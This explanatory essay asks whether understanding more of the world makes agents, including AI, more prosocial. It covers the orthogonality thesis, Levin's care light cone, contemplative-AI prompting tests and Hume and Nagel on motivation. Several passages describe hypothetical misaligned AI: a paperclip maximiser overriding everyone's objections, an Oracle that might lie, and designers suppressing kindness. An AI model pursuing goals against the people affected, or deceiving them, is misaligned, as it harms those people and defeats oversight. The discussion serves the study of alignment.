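# Whether a wider model of context and consequences makes agents more prosocial

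## What does the claim say?

Many people expect an agent that understands more of the world to treat others better. In the debate about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the claim is roughly that a system will tend to act more cooperatively or compassionately if it represents more of those it affects, more of the consequences of its acts and a longer stretch of the future. If that holds for intelligent agents in general, making powerful AI more capable would also help make it safe. If it doesn't, a system could foresee in detail all the harm its actions would cause and still take them.

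The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh argued in an Arab News column in October 2026 that high intelligence often goes with perspective-taking, long-term thinking and an aversion to needless suffering. An intelligence far beyond the human level might therefore discover that cruelty and domination are self-defeating, he wrote, though nobody knows, because nobody has observed such a mind. Craig Kaplan, who has built AI systems since the 1980s, was less hesitant. In a debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, he said that "the smarter an intelligent entity becomes, the more thoughtful it is." Shapira asked him to consider a machine built for slaughter that is also much smarter than any human. Kaplan thought such a machine would be smart enough to realise that killing everybody is not a good purpose.

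The standard reply is that an agent can realise this without caring about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this reply in *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that some people grow kinder as they learn, but take this to be a contingent fact about humans. An AI whose one overriding goal was to build tiny titanium cubes would get better at building them as it got smarter. It would have no reason to exchange that goal for friendship or justice, because it would judge the exchange, like any other act, by how many cubes resulted, and there would be fewer. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, likewise expects a superintelligence with bad final goals to keep them in most cases, whatever its capacity for moral judgement. All three are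 defending the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal.

### Prosocial conduct and world models

Prosocial conduct benefits others or a group, whether the agent acts out of concern for them or for its own gain. Not every psychologist would accept this definition. Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2021), in *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, reviewed 273 articles on the subject from four psychology journals and found that only 70 defined the term. Existing definitions go by the actor's intention, the result, or what society approves of. Someone who privately prays for a neighbour's health acts prosocially if intention is the test, but probably not if the result is. An employee who flatters the boss to win a promotion acts prosocially by either test, but researchers who define altruism by motive would not call the flattery altruistic,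 since the employee's ultimate goal is the promotion. The broad definition suits the present question because it leaves the motive open, and the two sides disagree mostly about motive.

A world model is an agent's internal representation of how things are and what its actions would lead to. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) says that a system with a world model can generate possible futures, compare them and act on the comparison. Engineers use the term loosely, including for video generators and learned simulators. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

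Competent agents seem to have some model of context and consequences. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that does well enough across a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. However, the proof assumes that the agent observes its environment in full, which no person or deployed chatbot does. Real agents' models are incomplete, and they differ in what they omit.

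An agent can widen its model by considering more of the affected parties, more of the consequences for each party, or a longer period of future time. None of these requires the others. For example, an economist may track a policy's effect on millions of people but look only at their incomes, and a parent may think forty years ahead about one child.

### The factory owner

Suppose a factory owner can gain 10 units by dumping waste into a river. A hundred people live downstream, and each will later lose 0.5 units, for a total of 50. The owner's view might widen by any of the three routes: he sees on a map that people live there, learns from a chemist that the waste causes illness as well as a smell, or looks past this year's accounts to the years in which people fall ill.

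A simple rule describes how the owner chooses. For each possible act, list what every party gains or loses at every time. Multiply each entry by the owner's concern for that party and by a discount for delay, add everything up, and pick the act with the highest total:

V(a) = Σᵢ Σₜ wᵢ · γᵗ · uᵢₜ(a)

Here uᵢₜ(a) is the gain or loss that the agent expects act *a* to bring to party *i* at time *t*. The concern weight wᵢ is how much that gain or loss counts in the agent's choice. The agent's weight on itself is 1. A weight of 0 on someone else means indifference, and a negative weight means spite. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, is how much a payoff one time step later counts relative to the same payoff now. With a γ of 0.9 per year, a loss five years away counts about 59% (0.9⁵) as much as the same loss now.

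The world model determines the u's and which parties and times appear in the sum, but not the w's. Automated planning separates the goal from the world model in the same way. *General agents contain world models* describes a planner as taking a world model and a goal and working out from them what to do.

Leave discounting aside for a moment and give the value of not dumping as 0. Then dumping is worth this much to four different owners, depending on how many of the people downstream they know about:

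| Owner's concern weight | Knows of nobody | Knows of 40 people | Knows of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (indifferent) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4 | −5 |
| −0.1 (spiteful) | 10 | 12 | 15 |

Widening an owner's model moves him along a row but never into another row, because it doesn't change how much weight he gives the harm. The indifferent owner dumps however well he foresees it. With full knowledge the total is 10 − 50w, where w is that weight, so an owner refuses to dump only if w is above 0.2. The owner at 0.1 still dumps. Full knowledge changes the decision only for the owner at 0.3, who would have dumped on a partial view.

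The spiteful owner becomes more willing to dump with every neighbour he discovers. If dumping cost him 3 instead of earning him 10, he wouldn't dump while he thought nobody lived on the river, but he would once he knew about all 100 neighbours, because he would then come out ahead by 2 (−3 + 5).

Owners who know about the harm and care about it may still go ahead out of impatience if the harm is delayed. If the illness comes five years later and γ is 0.9, the weight needed for refusal rises from 0.2 to about 0.34.

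Now suppose the only deterrent is a fine of 12, certain to arrive in five years. An indifferent owner refuses to dump if 12γ⁵ is more than 10, which requires γ above about 0.964. At γ = 0.95 the fine is worth about 9.3 to him now, so he dumps. He ignores the 50 in losses downstream, and would respond the same way to a fine for something harmless. More knowledge can also make things worse for the neighbours. If he learns that inspectors catch only four dumpers in five, the expected fine falls to 9.6 and he dumps however patient he is.

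The rule is crude, and it assumes that weights and model are separate, so it can't prove that understanding never creates concern. Someone who thinks understanding leads to compassion is claiming that the model affects the weights. The rule omits that causal link, so they have to say what it is.

### Width is not intelligence, and neither is deliberation

People who argue about the claim often conflate a wider model, greater intelligence and longer thought. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett define intelligence as AI safety research usually does, as the ability to obtain one's goals. A factory owner who is more intelligent in this sense might find a way to dump the waste that earns him 14 instead of 10. He knows no more about the people downstream than before, but only a concern weight above 0.28 would now stop him from dumping.

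An agent can be highly intelligent with a narrow model of the world. A chess program, for example, plays better than any human but models only one board. A model can also widen without the agent becoming more intelligent, as when a sentence in a prompt tells a language model who lives downstream.

Deliberation is the time an agent spends on its calculation. An owner who thinks all night may remember the village on the far bank, or he may only recheck his profit figures. Similarly, when a reasoning model (a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers) takes extra steps, those steps may account for more parties or only compute its own best payoff more exactly. Comparing more intelligent people with less intelligent ones, or reasoning models with quicker ones, is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a wider model of context and consequences, unless the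 researchers also know what the agents considered.

Across nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants, Myers and Everett found that people infer moral competence and even moral motivation from a machine's intelligence. In two of the pilot studies, participants rated the morality of an AI comparable to current ones, then rated it higher after reading that a breakthrough had made it more intelligent. The inference may be correct at present, since more capable models tend to match human moral intuitions better. But Myers and Everett attribute that correlation largely to deliberate safety training, and they note that capable models without such training don't show the same alignment.

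### Four versions of the claim

The factory owner can refuse for different reasons, and each gives a different version of the claim. A similar division goes back at least to *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010), where Fox and Shulman considered three ways in which intelligence might improve moral behaviour: instrumental motives, lasting benevolent dispositions, and valuing human welfare for its own sake. They judged each one either insufficient or unlikely to arise in a highly intelligent AI without deliberate design.

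In the most modest version, a wider view shows an agent that cooperation is in its own interest. The indifferent owner who looks far enough ahead to see the fine is one example, and Rafizadeh's suggestion that domination defeats itself also fits this version. Good evidence would be indifferent agents who start to cooperate when they look further ahead and stop when someone removes the reward or penalty. This version is plausible within its limits, but it protects only those who can reward or punish. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, a reply to the economist Scott Sumner, illustrates this limit by splitting his optimism into two predictions. The first is that cooperators will dominate the future, which the reply's author thinks is at least 90% likely. The second is that humans will be among those they cooperate with, and the author finds the trends on this less reassuring.

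In a bolder version of the claim, a wider view creates concern where there was none, so w itself goes up. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, proposed a mechanism on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He thinks empathy emerges because humans model others with the same circuit they use to model themselves, which is the efficient way. He offered this as a reason why AI that cares about sentient life may be easier to build, but he still wanted companies to set out to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this story for humans. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they guess that early humans predicted one another by using their own brains as a template, and that imagining being someone else affected their own feelings, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. But they object that an AI starts with no humanlike brain to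 reuse and must learn its model of humans from scratch.

To support the bolder version, an experimenter would have to start with an agent whose concern weight is zero, widen its model without changing anything else, and then find that it gives something up to help someone who can never return the help. The new behavior would also have to last and carry over to situations unlike the original one. This is a demanding test, mainly because it is so hard to widen the model without changing anything else.

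Others hold that wide concern is part of intelligence itself. The philosopher David Pearce argues in Qualia Computing's *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019) that a "full-spectrum" superintelligence would care about other minds because it would grasp their feelings and perspectives from the inside, without the human bias towards one's own. He allows that an insentient optimiser could fill the universe with bliss or agony without knowing what it was doing, but in his view it would lack part of full intelligence. The biologist Michael Levin and his colleagues also tie intelligence to concern through the "care light cone", their term for the extent in space and time of the states an agent cares about.

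No experiment can settle this version if it is only a definition. Rafizadeh acknowledges this risk: when he remarks that the most intelligent people tend to be among the kindest, he says he isn't using the usual definition of intelligence. To make this version a claim about the world, its defenders would need to show that unconcerned agents do worse at something everybody already counts as intelligence, such as predicting what others will do. One unconcerned agent that excelled at all such tasks would then count heavily against the claim.

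Finally, a wider view may help only agents that already have some concern for others, such as the owner at 0.3. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives leaded petrol as a historical case in a note. Once it became clear enough that the lead was damaging children's brains, legislators with quite different politics could agree, because none of them liked harming children. They had that dislike before the facts changed the policy. Evidence for this version would be an interaction, in which the same information moves agents with a positive weight, leaves indifferent ones where they were, and makes spiteful ones worse. The information should also fail to move agents whose weight is positive but too small to outweigh what they would give up, and factory farming looks like such a case. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* observes that most people know of the ethical concerns about the chickens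 but seem to respond mainly to cost.

### Games as tests

Much of the evidence comes from social dilemmas, situations in which each party does better by not cooperating, but all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does. In the simplest, the donation game, each of two players can give up an amount c to give the other a larger benefit b. If c is 2 and b is 5, two cooperators end up with 3 each and two defectors with nothing, but each player does better by keeping the 2, whatever the other does. Under the choice rule, a player cooperates in a single round only if wb is greater than c, which here requires a concern weight w above 0.4.

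The public goods game extends this to a group. Suppose four players have 10 each and can put any amount into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. A player who contributes 10 gets 5 of it back, and the other three gain 5 each. Everyone ends up with 20 if all four contribute everything, compared with 10 if nobody contributes. A player who doesn't expect the others to reciprocate will contribute only if they give each other player's payoff more than a third of the weight they give their own.

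When the same players meet repeatedly, the discount factor γ matters because a player who refuses to help today may lose the other's help tomorrow. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the subtitle "caring about the future promotes cooperation". A player with a γ close to 1 cares a great deal about the future in this sense, but can still care only about their own future payoffs.

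Inferring an agent's weight on others from its behaviour is harder than these sums suggest. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether five language models showed consideration for other AI agents in seven environments. Their behaviour was often consistent with it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 showed more consideration when it had to give up less to help, which the choice rule predicts even if the weight never changes. It also showed more when the recipient expressed more distress. It may have put more weight on the recipient, or it may have kept the same weight and estimated a larger loss. Only in the first case would the new information have increased its concern.

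Games also leave out most of the world. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), which tries to infer the motives behind AI agents' cooperation, warns that results from a highly simplified simulation may not predict behaviour in new settings. It also warns against dismissing an agent's cooperation as unreal because the agent may be guessing what its testers expect, since the behaviour is what ultimately matters. The people downstream might agree, because the river stays clean whatever the owner's reason for refusing to pollute it. But they would need to know his reason to predict what he will do if the legislature repeals the fine.

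## Is caring about more part of being more intelligent?

Michael Levin thinks that intelligence and care grow together, because he measures both by the size of an agent's goals. In a 2019 paper on the "computational boundary of a self", he proposed identifying any agent by the stretch of space and time that it can try to measure, model and affect. In 2022 he, the Buddhist scholar Thomas Doctor and three other colleagues argued that care drives intelligence to grow. If they are right, a superintelligence that cares about very little is almost a contradiction in terms, which casts doubt on the orthogonality thesis.

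### From bacteria to Bodhisattvas

Levin and his colleagues want a measure that works for anything with goals, including microbes, people, robots and engineered tissue. They start with a fairly ordinary definition of intelligence, as skill at reaching a goal when circumstances change. They then compare agents by how far their largest goals extend in space and time. A bacterium tries to manage the sugar concentration around it, using a little memory and prediction. A dog's goals extend further, but a dog probably can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months, whereas humans work towards things they won't live to see.

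In this account, an agent is kept working by stress, meaning the gap between the actual state of things and the state the agent is set to reach. Stress in this sense doesn't require feeling, so a thermostat in a cold room would be under stress. Care is concern to relieve stress, and intelligence is the capacity to identify stress and find relief for it. An agent that can be stressed by larger and more distant states is therefore more intelligent by definition.

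A simple agent monitors only its own condition, such as its energy or temperature, and acts when something is wrong. If the same sensors start to detect another being's condition, and a problem there triggers the same effort to fix it, the agent works to relieve the other's stress as well as its own. Levin and his colleagues think this makes the agent more intelligent, since its goals now cover more of the world. A more intelligent agent will also notice stress in more beings, which gives it more to care about, and the cycle repeats.

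Their best example is the body. Many cells are joined by channels called gap junctions, which let molecules pass directly from one cell into the next. When an injury sets off a spike of calcium in one cell, the calcium can spread to its neighbours. It carries no mark of which cell was injured, so each neighbour reacts as if the injury were its own. On this account the cells are no less selfish than before, but the self now includes many cells and can pursue larger goals, such as a limb with the right number of fingers, which no single cell could represent. Cancer reverses this process, as cells that lose their connections return to the goals of single-celled life and treat the rest of the body as their surroundings.

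The cell doesn't learn that its neighbour's injury matters. The signal arrives in a form the cell already responds to, so the same connection that informs the cell also makes it respond. People and AI systems mostly learn about others' distress knowing whose distress it is, so they can understand it without caring about it. A con artist, for example, may read a victim's fear very accurately and use it to get the money sooner.

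### The two light cones

In physics, a light cone contains the events that a signal could reach from a given point. Levin and his colleagues use the idea to define two light cones for an agent. The physical light cone contains the states the agent could reach from where it is now, and the care light cone contains the states it cares about. Either can extend beyond the other. A chess player who has lost both rooks and the queen may still hope for a checkmate that needs them. That checkmate is in the player's care light cone but not the physical one. The reverse is true of a forced win that is too many moves ahead for the player to see. In the factory example, the people downstream are within the owner's physical light cone because his waste gets to them, whether or not he thinks about them.

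In Mahāyāna Buddhism, a Bodhisattva vows to attain complete knowledge in order to help all sentient beings, everywhere and for all time. Taking the vow immediately makes a person's care light cone infinite but leaves their physical light cone unchanged, which is the largest possible gap between the two. Since "care translates into intelligence" in this scheme, Levin and his colleagues see the vow as the beginning of a path to unlimited intelligence.

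But taking the vow doesn't immediately enable a person to solve problems that were too hard for them the day before. Levin and his colleagues accept that the person's life will in many ways go on as before. Yet they began by measuring an agent by the largest goals it is *capable* of pursuing and by what it actually spends energy on, and the vow enlarges only what the person wants. It may well make them study harder over the following decades, but then the extra intelligence comes from the studying, and any enormous ambition might have the same effect.

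### Conquerors, paperclips and the Buddhist devil

An agent can have vast goals without being compassionate. Examples are a conqueror who wants to rule every country for a thousand years and the paperclip maximiser, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

In the theory, an agent cares about a state if it puts effort into controlling it, but in everyday speech, caring about people means wanting things to go well for them. The choice rule from the factory example distinguishes these meanings. A large care light cone means that many parties and times have a nonzero concern weight, which can be positive or negative. The spiteful owner at −0.1 has just as large a care light cone as the owner at 0.1, since both take an interest in all hundred neighbours. Levin and his colleagues come close to illustrating this when they say that a perfect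 chess player's care light cone would cover every possible board, since such a player need not want its opponent to do well.

They anticipate this objection. They imagine someone who vows to subjugate everyone in time and space for their own pleasure, and reply that this person's goals only look infinite. What one individual wants for themselves is limited and rather predictable, such as wealth, health and pleasure, whereas a Bodhisattva has to discover what each of countless different beings needs. That is a fair point about the goals, but it does little to show how much intelligence they require. To subjugate everyone, a conqueror has to find out what each person fears, what bribe they would take and how they might fight back. The paperclip maximiser's goal can be stated in one sentence, but achieving it despite the objections of everyone on the planet would require a deep understanding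 of people.

Levin and his colleagues also consider a harder case. Māra, sometimes called the Buddhist devil, wants nothing for himself. He vows to prevent the awakening of beings wherever they exist, the reverse of the Bodhisattva's vow. His goals are as large as the Bodhisattva's and just as much about others. Levin and his colleagues answer that Māra only wants things to stay as they are, which takes less measuring and modifying than an endless effort to transform them. I doubt that it takes less. If prisoners keep inventing new ways to escape, a jailer who has to foil every attempt must learn about as much as someone who helps them.

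Most of this chain consists of definitions, but the loop predicts that agents that take on others' needs should get better at solving problems in general. A researcher could train three copies of an AI agent in the same world with the same information, rewarding one for its own gains, one for helping others and one for thwarting them, and then test all three on unfamiliar problems. If the helper did best, the result would support Levin and his colleagues. If the helper and the thwarter improved equally, the improvement would be due to modelling other minds rather than to compassion.

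Levin and his colleagues ask whether a commitment to know everything would widen care in the way that a commitment to care widens knowledge, and they mostly answer no. They say knowledge for its own sake contains no drive to change anything and may end in passivity. In their account, then, care mainly leads to intelligence. People who hope that a smarter AI will be kinder need intelligence to lead to care, at least for an AI that became smart by some route other than caring.

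The best reply for Levin and his colleagues is to drop the inference and keep their advice to create only beings with a large capacity for outward-facing compassion. That advice would be odd if compassion arrived automatically. They could add that helping others is an unusually good way to learn, because others' needs are varied and never run out, while a conqueror who has won has little left to learn. The three-agent experiment could test that too, and the result would be worth knowing even if compassion turned out to be one good way to learn among several.

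### Four Buddhist principles for AI

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, take the idea into AI safety. (Later versions have the title *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*.) As an AI tries to relieve more kinds of suffering, they write, "scaling intelligence and scaling compassion become synonymous." They want to give AI a "Wise World Model", an understanding of reality from which good conduct follows without rules imposed from outside. It rests on four principles:

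- **Mindfulness:** the system keeps watch over its own processing and catches harmful subgoals early.
- **Emptiness:** it treats all its beliefs and goals as provisional.
- **Non-duality:** it recognises that the boundary between self and other is a construction.
- **Boundless care:** it wants to reduce the suffering of all beings, without favourites.

Mindfulness on its own helps an agent stick to whatever it was trying to do. Emptiness might instead weaken the paperclip maximiser's commitment to making paperclips. Laukkonen and colleagues model emptiness using active inference, a theory in which agents act to bring the world into line with their expectations, so goals are a kind of prior belief. They raise the agent's prior to a power α. At α = 1 the prior counts in full, and as α falls towards 0 the agent relies on it less. But lowering α weakens every goal, including kind ones, and gives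 no basis for choosing what should replace them.

The inference from understanding to compassion therefore depends on non-duality. Laukkonen and colleagues say that insight into non-duality "logically equates" the suffering of others with one's own. This doesn't follow, because someone who stops believing in a separate self might instead conclude that nobody's suffering deserves special attention, including their own. Non-duality also reduces selfishness, but the paperclip maximiser isn't selfish, since it would let itself be melted down if that made more paperclips.

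Laukkonen and colleagues partly concede the point. They say that emptiness and non-duality may not be enough to produce benevolent motives, so they add boundless care. In their equations, care enters through a parameter that makes others' distress count heavily in the system's predictions and actions. This parameter is close to a concern weight, and a designer would have to set it high. Similarly, the paperclip maximiser they describe as less likely to override human needs has an objective function that already includes those needs.

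They also acknowledge "cold wisdom", in which someone understands non-duality as a concept without becoming compassionate. They say such a person hasn't integrated the insight deeply enough. But if compassion is the only sign of deep integration, then people who understand non-duality and lack compassion can't be evidence against the theory.

### What the prompting tests found

Laukkonen and colleagues ran a pilot test on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. They took 100 requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers on subjects such as violent crime, self-harm and defamation. GPT-4o answered each request under seven conditions and also graded the answers from 0 to 100.

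| Condition | What the researchers added to the request | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 59.4 |
| Emptiness | Treat beliefs, goals and rules as provisional | 64.7 |
| Prior relaxation | Reflect on biases, possible harms and ethics before answering | 68.9 |
| Mindfulness | Watch for biases and harmful impulses, and correct them | 69.4 |
| Non-duality | Self and other aren't separate; consider everyone's well-being | 71.3 |
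| Boundless care | Put the relief of suffering first | 71.6 |
| Combined | All four principles | 74.7 |

The combined prompt beat the standard condition by 15.3 points. This is a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores) of 0.96, which researchers usually call large. Every other prompt except the emptiness prompt also produced a statistically significant gain.

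Some of the answers did become safer. When someone asked for the easiest way to impugn a person's moral character, GPT-4o normally offered some advice, but with the combined prompt it suggested talking to the person instead. It is hard to say how much of the gain was of this kind, because Laukkonen and colleagues asked the model for compassion and then gave marks for a compassionate tone. Wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance made up 40% of the score, and the grader had instructions to look for these rather than "just simple refusals". When asked for help with cheating in a test, the model without an added prompt replied that it couldn't assist, which is safe but would do badly on that 40%. With the boundless care prompt, the model sympathised at length and recommended a few hours of focused study.

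The pilot also had no condition with an ordinary instruction to be kind or avoid harm. The closest was prior relaxation, which consisted mainly of instructions to reflect on biases, harms and ethics. It achieved 9.4 of the 15.3 points without mentioning compassion or interdependence.

In a separate test using the prisoner's dilemma, Laukkonen and colleagues report that their principles raised cooperation with an effect size (Cohen's d) above 7, according to *Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling*, a blog post by Shimo, a developer. This is less surprising than it looks, because the standard deviation can be very small when a model plays almost identically every time. For example, a rise from 40% to 90% cooperation with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points gives a d of about 7.

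Shimo ran a small version of the game on three models. Each model played 20 rounds against each of six fixed strategies, once without the four principles and once with them in its instructions. Players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 5 and the other got nothing.

| Model | Cooperation without the principles | Cooperation with them | Cohen's d |
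|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52.5% | 99.2% | 1.11 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 61.7% | 70.0% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.0% | 87.5% | 0.32 |

Shimo concludes that smarter models are harder to steer with ethical prompts, but three models with one game per pairing can't establish that. The models differ in design and training as well as ability, and GPT-4o-mini, which cooperated most to begin with, responded more to the prompts than Qwen 3.5 did.

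The results against particular opponents are more informative. One opponent defects in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Qwen 2.5 normally got stuck in mutual defection with it, but with the principles it cooperated throughout, which earns far more points. A selfish player who looked a few rounds ahead would have done the same. Another opponent always defects, so a player only loses points by cooperating with it. Against this opponent, the principles raised Qwen 2.5's cooperation from 5% to 95%, and it lost 96 to 1. Shimo calls this "blind compassion", but an impartial agent would also play that way. Each act of cooperation lost the model 1 point and gave the opponent 4 more, so any concern weight above 0.25 would justify it.

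The score doesn't show whether the model had come to value the opponent's points or was just following instructions. Obedience is the simpler explanation, because the same method can also reduce cooperation. In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) found that GPT-3.5 cooperated more when they prompted it to be altruistic and less when they prompted it to be selfish. The selfish prompt changed the model's behavior, but few people would say it deepened the model's understanding of reality.

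A better test would teach a model about interdependence without asking it to care about anyone, then compare it with models given either neutral text of the same length or a plain request to be kind. Of the prompts Laukkonen and colleagues tried, the emptiness prompt comes closest to describing reality without asking for compassion, and it was the only one whose gain wasn't statistically significant.

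## Can better understanding change what an agent wants?

David Hume thought that facts could change what people do but not, by themselves, what they ultimately want. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he argued that reason discovers what is true and what leads to what, but that these discoveries move only people who already want something. He allowed that reason can correct some desires. A man who wants a glass because he thinks it holds wine will stop wanting it when he learns that it holds vinegar, and a traveller who wants to cross a river will lose interest in a bridge when she hears that it has collapsed. But if a desire involves no false belief and the person has chosen means that work, Hume saw nothing left for reason to correct, and he wrote that even preferring the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger is not contrary to reason.

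If Hume is right, nothing the factory owner discovers can change his concern weights unless he already has another desire that bears on them, such as a wish to be a decent person.

### Possible minds and likely minds

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard statement of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An AI could excel at all three and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

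Hume's view would support the thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate on their own, an AI might have another desire strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It might even be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires.

Stuart Armstrong, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, published a longer defence of the thesis, *General purpose intelligence*, in 2013. He starts by conceding that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that tried to pursue it. He therefore defends a narrower version, in which the goal must be feasible to describe and must not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

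His most useful argument concerns an Oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions, and answers them accurately. Anyone who had an Oracle could connect it to an ordinary AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The ordinary AI would ask the Oracle what would follow from each possible action and pick the one that yields the most paperclips, so the pair would behave like a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Anyone who thinks superintelligence must be kind therefore has to hold that nobody could build an Oracle, or that the Oracle would care enough about the paperclip plan to refuse or lie. Either is a strong claim, since every intelligent agent already has to predict consequences.

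Armstrong also considers designers with bad goals who learn that clever AIs tend to become kind. They would treat this as a fault and try everything to prevent it. All superintelligences could end up kind only if every such attempt failed.

The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it doesn't establish how likely any of them is. Bostrom says in a note that the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal, and Armstrong thinks its practical use is mainly as a warning to designers. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) emphasizes the words "could be" in Bostrom's picture of an AI that could be programmed with stable and overwhelming final goals. That possibility is enough for Bostrom's reply to his critics, but a forecast would also need to estimate how likely such an AI is.

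As some evidence about real minds, Armstrong lists famous scientists whose morals ranged from Darwin's to those of Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme in the Second World War. The list shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee decency, but it can't show whether intelligence makes decency more likely. Someone who thinks it does can still accept the orthogonality thesis. The thesis's real opponents make the stronger claim that enough understanding makes some goals impossible, or at least hard to keep.

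### Tomorrow's headache and other people's

Most people will pack painkillers for a trip because they may have a headache tomorrow, even though nothing hurts today. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), thought that ordinary prudence of this kind had the same structure as concern for others. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person who will have a reason to want something later has a reason to provide for it now, because the present is only one time among others that are equally real.
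2. Each person is likewise only one among many, all equally real.
3. Someone who sees that they have a reason to act must be able to make the same judgement about themselves from outside, as merely *someone*, and it must motivate them just as much.
4. So it can't matter whose pain it is. If there is a reason for anyone to relieve it, there is a reason for everyone to.

Philosophers now call a reason of this kind agent-neutral. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, I should phone a friend because it would make someone happy. That reason is agent-neutral, so calling an equally lonely stranger would do as well. My reason would be agent-relative if I should call because it would make *my friend* happy. Nagel argued in 1970 that people who accept only agent-relative reasons are committed to a kind of solipsism, as if theirs were the only real mind.

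An egoist can easily answer Nagel's argument by saying that everyone, including her, has a reason to pursue their own interests and nobody has a reason to pursue anyone else's. When she plays chess, she knows that her opponent is real and has an excellent reason to take her queen, but she still has no reason to help him. Prudence also differs from altruism because the person who makes the sacrifice gets the benefit later. Nicholas Sturgeon attacked Nagel's argument at length in 1974, and Nagel gave it up. Powell, in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism*, thinks that any argument of this kind must fail.

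Thomas (2026), in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, tries to revive it. He imagines a being that knows every fact about everyone, including what it is like to be each of them. The being controls what two people, A and B, do, and has no reason to favour either. It then finds itself in A's mind. Thomas argues that it has learned nothing, because it already knew that A has the experience of being A, so it can't have gained a reason to put A first.

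This is a good way to ask what "because it's mine" adds to a reason. But Thomas acknowledges that the being treats A and B equally only because it has no reason to treat them differently, and that it has no reason yet to promote anyone's interests. In terms of the choice rule, he has argued that all the concern weights should be equal, and they are equal if they are all zero. To get benevolence, he would have to add a principle that decisions should promote interests, because the being doesn't get that principle from knowing every fact.

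### Moral facts that motivate

Some philosophers think that morality is a matter of fact, and that nobody can fully grasp a moral fact and remain indifferent to it. Together these views suggest a short argument:

1. Some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them (moral realism).
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would find out which.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is to some degree motivated not to do it (motivational internalism).
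4. So a sufficiently intelligent agent would have some motivation to act morally.

The motivation that comes with a moral judgment may be weak. Many people sincerely judge that they shouldn't drive home after drinking, then do it anyway. An AI with a weak moral motive and an overwhelming desire for paperclips would make paperclips. Bostrom adds that an agent might be an excellent planner but lack some other faculty needed to understand moral facts.

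*The Domain of Orthogonality* argues, against Bostrom, that if there are moral truths that motivate whoever grasps them, they would rule out a large part of the possible combinations of goals and intelligence. This seems right if ordinary inquiry uncovers such truths, since it would be odd for an agent to master physics and psychology and miss them. It is less clear that ordinary inquiry does uncover them, because an agent can become very good at predicting what people will do, including what they will condemn, without ever asking what it should do itself. Some researchers suspect that language models pick up a general idea of goodness from their training, but a model could have that idea without being motivated by it.

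Internalists could reply that an AI that predicts moral verdicts without caring about them isn't making moral judgements. That would make their principle true by definition, but the AI would be just as dangerous. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) expected a superintelligence to be better than humans at ethics, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking well, but he thought its original motives would be up to its designers.

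Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, hold that a machine that fails to do what there is good reason to do isn't really intelligent, no matter how sophisticated it is or how well it satisfies human preferences. This doesn't conflict with Bostrom's claim, because he uses the word "intelligent" differently. Wright and Sparks want engineers to build machines that reflect on which ends are worth having, which they wouldn't need to urge if every capable planner already did so.

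### Learning what a goal means

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, thinks an AI might become ethical without discovering any moral facts, just by trying to understand its instructions. His example is a superintelligence told to "maximise paperclips". The instruction leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that nobody can ever use because the AI has turned all the paper and all the people into more paperclips. Programmers couldn't settle every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its goal was.

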